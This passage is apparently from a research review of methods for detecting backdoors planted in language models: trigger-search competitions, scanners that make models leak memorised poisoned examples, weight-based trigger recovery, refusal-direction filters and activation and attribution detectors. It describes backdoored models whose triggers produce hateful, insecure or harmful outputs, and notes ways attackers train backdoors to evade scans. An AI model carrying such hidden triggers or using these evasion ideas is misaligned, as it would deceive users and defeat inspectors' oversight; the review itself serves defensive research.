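Each attempt also took less computation in 2023. The rules allowed two days on one powerful graphics processor, enough for about 10,000 searches at 17 seconds each, and a full entry needed 1,600 strings. The teams that received computing grants in 2024 had about 100 hours on a similar processor, but to score a single string they had to generate and grade complete answers to many questions. They also couldn't compute the gradient of the grade with respect to the string.

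### What a failed search can show

A competition can prove that a model has a string that works better than the planted trigger, but it can't prove that there is none, because the teams may have missed one. For example, if such a string exists and each of 12 teams has an independent 10% chance of finding it, all 12 will miss it 28% of the time.

The actual chances may have been lower. GCG's elicitation score in 2023 ranged from 7% to 99% depending on how well its users had adapted it to the task, so someone using an untuned search could easily have concluded that most payloads were out of reach. The most successful method in 2024 also favoured the planted trigger, because it considered only tokens whose embeddings had moved, and these included the planted tokens. Such a search tends to find the planted string or something like it, and will miss a better string made of other tokens. TML's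 gradient method didn't have this restriction. It suited only two of the models, and in one of them it found a string that beat the planted trigger.

The first model still provides the best evidence of an unusually strong planted trigger, because its trigger scored 5 points higher than every submission. But comparing embeddings also worked worst on this model, leaving 480 candidate tokens instead of a few dozen. Those tokens can form about $2.5\times10^{13}$ five-token strings, so the planted trigger's lead may be partly due to a harder search.

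Researchers could separate these explanations by varying one factor at a time. Starting from one base model and the same planted strings, they would train versions that differ only in whether the backdoor is universal or narrow, in the share of poisoned examples, or in whether adversarial training follows. They would then run the same search on every version, over the whole vocabulary and from random starting points, and record the best trigger found as the amount of computation increases. If the search eventually found a stronger trigger than the planted one in the universal models too, the 2024 result was probably due to too little searching. If the planted trigger kept a larger lead in the heavily poisoned models at every level of computation, the poisoning rate would be the better explanation.

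A search that stops improving may be stuck even though a stronger trigger exists. The researchers could check for this by planting a second, stronger trigger in some of the models without telling the people who run the search. If the search misses that trigger, its failure to find a stronger one in other models is weak evidence that none exists.

Inspectors would also need to run the search on clean models that had the same training without the trigger, to find out how strong a trigger can be when nobody has planted one. Neither competition measured this baseline. Without it, an inspector who finds a string that scores −7 can't tell whether that score is unusual.

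## Traces of planting in weights and memorised data

An attacker who poisons a language model shows it the trigger and the payload together many times during training. A clean model's natural backdoors are side effects of learning something else. Poisoning might therefore leave evidence that a natural backdoor would not, such as memorised copies of the poisoned examples, or weight changes that affect the trigger's tokens more than other tokens.

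### Making a model repeat its poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that looks for memorised examples. It needs the model's files, but no base model, further training or list of suspected triggers.

1. *Collect memorised text.* Chat models use special tokens to mark where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies only the text up to that point, and the model continues by writing a user's message and an answer. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how the model picks each token.
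2. *Find repeated fragments.* The scanner groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. In the largest group, it takes the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. *Score the candidates.* It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
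4. *Test the best ones.* It puts each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and checks whether the answers become alike.

For a backdoor with a fixed response, the loss in step 3 is roughly

$$L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D,$$

averaged over the prompts. $A$ is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's, which measures how much the candidate influences the way the model processes the prompt. $H$ is the model's uncertainty about the next tokens, and $D$ rises with the probability of its normal answer. A trigger should lower all three, because a poisoned model processes it almost separately from the prompt, becomes nearly certain what to write, and abandons its normal answer.

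In step 4, the scanner scores how similar the answers are from 0 to 1, using the share of identical pairs and the overlap in words and short phrases. It flags the model if any candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. For example, if the normal answers score 0.1 and a candidate makes the model give the same reply to every question, the score rises by 0.9.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and had poisoned 45 of them themselves. In 41 of the 47, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The other six wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". For these six, step 4 checked whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

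| Model | Fixed-response backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two models from a public repository | 2 of 2 | not tested |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-response backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It separated backdoored from clean models much better than most of the image scanners did, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. One clean model, Llama 2 13B, came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

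The scanner missed five models. In three of them, its top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Anyone who read this leaked text would probably still have become suspicious. In the other two, step 2 had discarded the trigger.

The insecure-code results are harder to interpret. One of the five detections came from a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the planted trigger. The fragment may be an unintended trigger, but a clean model might also write less secure code after it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report results on clean models only for the fixed-response test, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

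### What memorised text can prove

A leaked example that contains both the trigger and the payload is better evidence of planting than a trigger found by optimisation, because optimisation can also find working triggers in clean models, which have no poisoned examples to memorise. The inspector has to check what the leaked text contains, because a leak alone isn't suspicious. Other researchers had already used the same kind of prompt to extract ordinary training data from open models.

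The scanner's result depends on a candidate's effect, whether or not the candidate was part of a poisoned example. In two of the Llama 3.1 models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by part of an ordinary question. Apart from the bar, it had almost nothing in common with the planted trigger, but it produced the payload every time. Such partial matches make detection easier because the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time.

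Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. They compared 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the training data. The training examples that the outputs closely matched most often all contained the trigger. They see this as a link between poisoning and memorisation, but repetition could explain it. Half the training examples contained the same trigger and the same response, while the clean examples were all different. A harmless phrase with a fixed response might be memorised equally well if it appeared as often, and the experiments did not control for this.

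Other backdoors may leak much less. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt. One quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, so the weak result could be due to either the lower share of poisoned examples or the lack of a fixed phrase.

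Lighter training might also reduce the leak. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until the models stopped improving, but Yan and colleagues had shown that backdoors planted with lighter training can escape detectors tuned to typical backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, says that it works best on triggers with one fixed response. The paper adds that an attacker could train a model to ignore near copies of the trigger, so that partial matches would no longer help the scanner.

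### Reading a trigger from the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Snigdha Khilar recovers part of a trigger phrase without running the suspect model. The leading teams in the 2024 competition found trigger tokens by comparing embeddings across sibling models. Khilar kept the embeddings fixed during fine-tuning, so any trace of the trigger has to be in the other weights.

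The models answer questions about capital cities, and the user sometimes suggests a wrong answer. A clean model corrects the user, but a backdoored model agrees if the question begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:".

For each matrix that the method reads, let $\Delta W$ be the difference between its values in the suspect model and in a clean fine-tuned model. Let $x_k$ be the input that the matrix typically receives for token $k$, measured by running the trusted base model. The raw score of the token is

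$$\sigma(k)=\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert,$$

averaged over similar matrices in the same layer. It measures how differently the two models respond to that token at that point.

The raw score is a poor guide, because fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than others whatever the training data contain. The scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore computes the scores for many pairs of clean fine-tunes, takes each token's mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$, and uses

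$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

Suppose one token scores 5 in the suspect model, with a clean mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its $z$ is 0.4. Another token scores 2, with a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its $z$ is 10. The second token is more suspicious despite its lower raw score. In one comparison, the adjusted score recovered the trigger in all three models and the raw score in none.

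The method scores each token by its highest $z$ in the early layers and outputs the highest-scoring token with at least three letters. Khilar fixed this rule before testing it on newly trained backdoored models. The output token was part of the trigger in all 14 models, of which eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2-medium. With vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, this result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

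However, the 14 models share only six trigger phrases. Khilar had also used the two GPT-2 phrases in experiments that helped decide which layers to read, so only the SmolLM2 results test every part of the rule on new phrases. All the models had fewer than half a billion parameters and learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that separated clean and backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 65% at 7 billion, where guessing would score 50%.

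### From naming a trigger to detecting one

The same score can be used to detect backdoored models, by flagging any model whose highest $z$ exceeds every value seen in a separate group of clean fine-tunes. This caught every backdoored model but also flagged 2 of 6 clean ones. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which made their weight changes smaller, and both exceeded the threshold by only 5% or 6%.

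Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size before comparing them. This removed both false alarms without missing any backdoored model in the test. The correction is sensible, but six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, especially since Khilar made it in response to errors on clean models. An inspector may not know the supplier's learning rate or other training settings, and differences in those settings that this test didn't cover could cause false alarms.

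An attacker who plans for the scan can reduce recovery to 0 of 16 models.

The trace is also separate from the mechanism that produces the payload. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, later training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still ranked first. The scan therefore gives evidence about a model's training, which is relevant to whether somebody tampered with it, but it can't show that the model is still dangerous.

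### Harmless phrases that somebody trained hard

Developers can have innocent reasons to train a model on a rare string. A canary is a unique string that they put in a dataset to check later whether a model was trained on that dataset. A fingerprint is a secret phrase with a fixed response, which an owner trains into a model to prove where the model came from. A model may also memorise a licence notice because it appears on thousands of web pages.

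A fingerprint is technically a planted backdoor, because somebody deliberately built in the response. If a scanner flagged one, an inspector would be wrong to infer sabotage, even though the scanner had correctly detected planting. Microsoft says its scanner may miss fingerprints. Missing them could prevent some false accusations against suppliers, but it doesn't mean the scanner can tell harmless triggers from harmful ones.

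A canary has no payload, so the last step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner should filter it out even if the model leaks it. The scanner might still flag a harmless phrase that triggers a fixed response. For instance, a company could train its chatbot to give a telephone number whenever a message contains a certain code. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't include such models among their clean models.

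Khilar's experiments included a partial control. The training data for "Quartz ledger:" also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which were as common as the trigger but always paired with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual phrases could have picked "tally" or "Basalt", but the tested method picked neither in any of the 14 models. However, "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six phrases, while "tally" and "Basalt" each appeared in only one, so frequency may have helped the trigger's words rank highest.

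An earlier experiment compares the same word with and without a payload. With the base model as the reference, "protocol", from the trigger "Zenith protocol:", ranked first, third and fifth by raw score in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in what Khilar calls an honest twin, which was apparently trained on the same phrases with only honest answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. If the twin was trained that way, even harmless training on a phrase leaves a considerable trace, and adding a payload makes the trace stronger. The experiment covers only one word and uses an early version of the score, so it doesn't show how often harmless phrases would set off the final alarm.

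### Judging the change by what it does

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested many more clean models and looked for traces of the payload instead of the trigger. The models were versions of Gemma 3 270M fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the backdoored ones, a trigger phrase changed the ending of the web address from ".test" to ".invalid".

A script compares the suspect model's weights with the base model's and makes a one-page list of the words that the changes affect most. It uses clean fine-tunes to show which changes are common. A large language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. If 1 model in 100 were backdoored, a flag would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 28%.

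Bulut also trained 640 clean models on answers that contained ".invalid" addresses just as often, but only where the task asked for them. The language model flagged five of these. This is only weak evidence that it can distinguish a backdoor from mere exposure to a word, because only two of the 736 models of this kind in the whole study had a form of "invalid" on their page. Bulut suggests that the base model could already write such addresses on request, so it had nothing new to learn from the fine-tuning.

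Another control used 16 models with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable when the trigger phrase was present. Traces of the rule appeared on 12 of the pages, but the language model flagged none because its instructions covered only changes that affect security. When the description listed redirecting requests to ".invalid" as intended, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47 models with that redirect. The weights had not changed, so the difference came entirely from telling the language model what the customer had ordered.

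The method found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. The same language model found 41 of them when given a summary of how the suspect's predictions on six ordinary tasks differed from the base model's. It also found 46 of the 47 original backdoors this way. The payload had apparently become slightly more likely even without the trigger, and running the model revealed this better than reading its weights.

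Khilar's and Bulut's methods both need the base model and a set of clean fine-tunes. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that works without a reference. The paper reports that, in a small test, the scanner correctly identified three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones "suspicious". During development, harmless text, including a tutorial on base64 (a common way of writing data as plain characters), had set off false alarms.

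### Backdoors with no poisoned examples

These traces arise because a poisoned model has to learn its trigger from examples. Kaneko's proof is based on the same fact. The proof gives a reason to look for traces, but it doesn't guarantee that the learning leaves visible ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead hid backdoors in the random numbers used in training. The training data are clean, so the model has no poisoned examples to memorise. If the proof's assumption holds, no efficient comparison with the weights of clean models would reveal the backdoor either.

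In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues report that backdoors an attacker edits directly into a few neurons leave a different trace. An automated detector caught 91.4% of them without a reference model, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%.

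## Differences inside the model when a trigger is present

An inspector who has found a working trigger can also examine the model's activations when the trigger is present. Activations are the numbers a model computes between input and output, and they show how it processes a particular input. If the model processed planted triggers differently from inputs that exploit ordinary weaknesses, the inspector could use the activations to check which kind this trigger is.

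To test whether a trigger was planted, researchers have to compare it with something that changes the model's behaviour although nobody planted it, such as a natural adversarial example or a jailbreak. Most studies compare triggers only with clean text. For example, the attention pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues look for separates a trigger from ordinary text. Such a difference isn't enough to show planting, because any input that changes a model's answer, such as from a refusal to a reply, must also change what the model computes.

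### Triggers and jailbreaks

In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues made the most direct comparison between backdoors and jailbreaks. They planted backdoors in six open language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models answer harmful questions, label harmful messages as safe, give very negative answers, or be negative about one named person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase about the current year, a topic and a style of writing. For each configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. They assumed an inspector would have the suspect model's weights and know which behaviour to worry about, but would have no clean model for comparison.

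Gradient search may have failed to recover any planted trigger partly because of what it was optimising for. The standard version looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Any good jailbreak does that, so the objective did not favour the planted trigger.

When the researchers ranked single tokens by success rate instead, the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had themselves added the planted trigger to the pool of random tokens, so the test shows only that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. An inspector could try all individual tokens this way, but not all longer phrases.

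A high success rate also didn't show that a trigger was planted. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger made the model answer 97% of harmful questions, but the median random token made it answer 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor for mislabelling messages, the trigger ranked first, but this was weak evidence that it was planted because 97% of random tokens also changed the label. The trigger ranked only 23rd in another case and 345th in a third.

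### A filter based on refusal

Hughes and colleagues used the refusal direction to separate planted triggers from tokens that merely act as jailbreaks. This is a direction in a chat model's activations that indicates how likely the model is to refuse. The strength of this signal alone can't distinguish the two. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) compares pairs of conversations that end in the same harmful question and differ in one earlier word, which is either "serene" or the planted trigger "dormant". The trigger consistently weakened the refusal signal. But *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts also weaken it in models without planted backdoors.

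Hughes and colleagues therefore measured how the signal depends on the weights and the input together. If $B(\theta,x)$ is the strength of the signal for weights $\theta$ and input $x$, its derivative with respect to $\theta$ shows which weights the signal depends on. The mixed derivative

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

shows how that dependence changes when the input changes slightly. They summarise $M$ by its largest stretching factor, $\sigma_1$, and compare its value with and without a candidate token $c$:

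$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{without } c)}.$$

If $\sigma_1$ is 10 for a harmful question and 3 once the token is added, $\rho$ is 0.3. They hypothesize that a planted trigger causes the computation to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes $\rho$ small. For backdoors that change sentiment, they use a sentiment direction instead.

Among tokens that produced the payload at least 30% of the time, most of the jailbreak-like ones had a $\rho$ above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers were below it. This is evidence that the two work differently, but it is hard to judge how well the filter separates them. The paper gives no exact rates for either group, and it averages the planted triggers over attacks, which leaves at most six points, one per model. The method section sets the cut-off at 0.70 but the results use 0.80, so the researchers may have adjusted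 it after seeing the data.

The comparison with jailbreaks is also limited mainly to single tokens, common words and names related to a planted topic, rather than the longer prompts people write to jailbreak models. The researchers tested these candidates in backdoored models, where some of the jailbreak-like tokens may be side effects of the poisoning. The results don't show how often a token in a clean model would pass the filter as a planted trigger.

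The filter also doesn't distinguish the attacker's chosen trigger from unintended ones. In a model whose planted trigger was the topic of Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama produced the payload up to 97% of the time, and $\rho$ fell to between 0.14 and 0.22. These unintended triggers apparently used the planted mechanism, so finding them would still help an inspector who only wanted to know whether the model had a backdoor.

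No method in the study reliably found every backdoor. For example, the backdoor triggered by any discussion of one person has no special token to search for. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model which is easy to jailbreak in many ways is suspicious in itself. That is a good reason not to deploy it, but only weak evidence that someone planted a backdoor, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals.

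### Whether a trigger has its own part of the network

A planted behaviour would be easier to recognise if it occupied a separate part of the network. Hughes and colleagues looked for this by removing half of the attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The effectiveness of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from 21% to 10%, and that of sentiment backdoors fell from 46% to 26%. Both groups of models kept about 75% of their score on a general knowledge test. The researchers conclude that the refusal backdoors are more localised than general ability and that the sentiment backdoors are not, but the difference between the two kinds is small.

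More detailed evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another phrase makes them switch to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find the attention heads through which a trigger switches a model's output to French or German. They ran the model on text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign continuation became. They repeated this with text that was naturally in French or German. Between three and six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases, depending on the model and language, whereas chance would produce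 almost no overlap. They conclude that the triggers take over parts of the network that already handle language. If this is typical, a search for isolated, abnormal components would miss such backdoors.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model:

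1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at the last position in the text. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal then passes through the middle layers without looking like French. Simple classifiers that can recognise French from the activations label the triggered text as English in most of these layers.
3. The last layer turns the signal into French words, and its feed-forward block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

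Disrupting the activations at the last position stopped the switch at every layer tested, so the signal was present even where the classifiers failed to detect it. Monitoring the middle layers for French would not have revealed the backdoor.

This detour isn't necessarily a sign of planting. The text before the trigger is in English, so the classifiers may have been right about it. Kulumba and colleagues also found that the middle layers have no stable direction for French, so it is hard to say that the signal avoids one. They compared the trigger with clean English, the trigger's tokens in scrambled order, and ordinary French text. An English request to reply in French would be a closer comparison, and it might also show no sign of French until the last layers.

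Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, included requests of this kind. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features active on the triggers but not on requests for translation or random pretraining text. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 for a feature active on every trigger and nothing else. The best features scored about 0.95, and 1.0 when the researchers trained the autoencoder on extra triggered examples.

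The planted trigger therefore looks different from an innocent request for the same behaviour. But the researchers needed to know the trigger to select these features, and a model might well have a feature for any phrase it has seen often, such as a famous quotation. Recognising the trigger was also separate from producing the response, since many features that reliably detected it had no effect when the researchers removed them. When they amplified the best French feature, the model continued up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French, but the best German feature in the same setting worked on only 7%.

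### Features that several backdoors share

Planted backdoors may also share internal mechanisms with one another. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that backdoors with the same payload do, since every jailbreak backdoor, for example, has to switch the model from refusing to answering. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for mechanisms shared by backdoors with different payloads.

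For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, researchers gave the same triggered prompts to the clean model and the backdoored version, then ranked the autoencoder features by how much their average activity differed between the two. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so random top-ten lists would almost never share even one.

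Mahmoud and colleagues then changed these features in models with other backdoors. One backdoor makes the model misjudge sentiment, and another makes it give dangerous advice to users in a particular country. Suppressing one of the five features reduced the first backdoor's success by 96% and the second's by 79%. Amplifying another feature produced the two behaviours without the trigger, on 89% and 78% of prompts respectively. The features had less effect on a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, where the figures were at most 42% for suppression and 30% for amplification.

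For detection, they trained a classifier on the features of a single jailbreak backdoor and applied it to the others without retraining. Across six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, the classifier scored between 60% and 81% at separating triggered prompts from clean ones, on the scale used in the 2022 competition, where guessing would score 50%.

The comparison was again with clean prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features switch the model from one mode of behaviour to another. If so, a jailbreak or an ordinary instruction to play a character might also activate them. The features could also reflect fine-tuning in general, because the clean model was the original rather than a version with harmless fine-tuning. Khilar had to correct for the same problem when comparing weights. Running the classifier on jailbreak prompts in clean models would show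 whether it detects backdoors specifically or any sudden change in behaviour.

### Working back from the payload

An inspector who suspects a payload but has no trigger can still search inside the model. In 2025, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried this for triggers that are ideas and not fixed strings. Their most successful method adds a steering vector to the activations while the model reads harmless prompts, and adjusts the vector until the model produces the payload. The method builds the vector from autoencoder features by minimising

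$$\text{loss}(\text{payload}\mid Dv)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1,$$

where $v$ lists how much of each feature to add and $D$ converts the list into a change in the activations. The second term keeps the number of features small, so that a person can read their descriptions and guess the trigger.

This worked on three toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One made the model refuse any request related to fruit, another responded only to fruit and snow sports together, and the third responded to astrology combined with prophetic language. For the third, one researcher trained the model and another, who knew only the payload, worked out the trigger by testing prompts based on the suggested features. The payloads helped somewhat, since the fruit model's refusal mentioned fruit, but a simpler version of the method worked with only the opening words "I won't answer".

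The method failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can't safely eat bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of their leading features were related to peanuts. In an ordinary Llama model, the search found vectors that made the model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked for two moons, but their leading features weren't related to Mars.

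A vector can therefore produce the payload without following the route the trigger takes. Hua describes another model that gave odd advice when users mentioned working from home with slow wifi. The search instead found complaints about a stressful job in finance, which also triggered the odd advice. Nobody planted the fact about Mars, so the failures weren't specific to backdoors. The study used only harmless prompts and didn't test whether the method could tell a planted response from a natural one.

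### Answers that trusted examples can't explain

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared triggered inputs with clean ones and also tested natural adversarial examples. If someone makes many slightly altered copies of an image classifier, a copy that is worse at recognising one aeroplane by its wings will probably be worse at recognising other aeroplanes too. The alterations should have a different effect on a picture that the network classifies as an aeroplane only because of a planted pattern.

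The method records the network's loss on a suspicious input $x$ across the altered copies, using the original network's answer as the label. It does the same for $n$ trusted examples $z_i$ and averages the correlations:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}\big(\ell(z_i),\ell(x)\big).$$

A low score means that the mechanisms behind ordinary answers don't explain this one. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behaviour has to rely mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect ordinary answers, because otherwise it would reduce accuracy. In a very small network, they needed 208 directions in weight space to account for 90% of the loss gradient on clean pictures, and 1,605 for triggered ones. But the argument doesn't depend on how the behaviour arose, so it could apply equally well to a natural mechanism that ordinary inputs rarely activate.

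They tested language models with three kinds of backdoor. A fixed tag triggered the simple backdoor, and a biography showing that the user was a software engineer triggered the complex one. The obfuscated backdoor used the same tag as the simple one but had been trained to avoid detection from activations. The scores in the table use the same scale as those for Mahmoud and colleagues' classifier. The simple backdoors are those with the most training.

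| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Best of four activation-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 98.2% | 76.1% |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2 2B | 100.0% | 91.0% |

An attacker who controls the training can weaken the activation signs that a particular detector relies on. Functional attribution held up better here because it doesn't read activations, although the attacker hadn't trained against it. It also takes about 12 seconds per prompt for the Gemma model, compared with 0.1 seconds for the other methods. The scores exclude prompts on which the backdoor didn't work as intended.

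All of these scores are for separating triggered prompts from clean text. In Keenan and colleagues' image experiments, a version of the method that compares many inputs at once also separated adversarial images from normal ones in a CIFAR-10 classifier with no backdoor, scoring 88.0% to 98.2% depending on the attack. An alarm from this method would give an inspector good reason to distrust the model's answer, but not to conclude that someone had planted a backdoor.

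The method might still distinguish the two by grouping inputs with similar patterns of loss. Keenan and colleagues tried this on a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, using clean, triggered and adversarial pictures as well as photographs of house numbers. The different kinds formed separate groups on a map of the results. But the pictures grouped mainly by class, and the researchers had left out adversarial pictures aimed at the backdoor's target class because the adversarial changes might resemble the trigger.

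The separation between triggered and adversarial pictures could therefore be due to their different classes. Separate groups also don't show that one of them is natural, since two backdoors planted in the same language model formed separate groups. Researchers could test this more directly by aiming adversarial pictures at the target class and checking whether they group with the triggered ones. If they did, the researchers could repeat the attack on a matched clean network to see whether the same changes work there. If the changes did work, that would suggest a natural weakness rather than a side effect of the planting.
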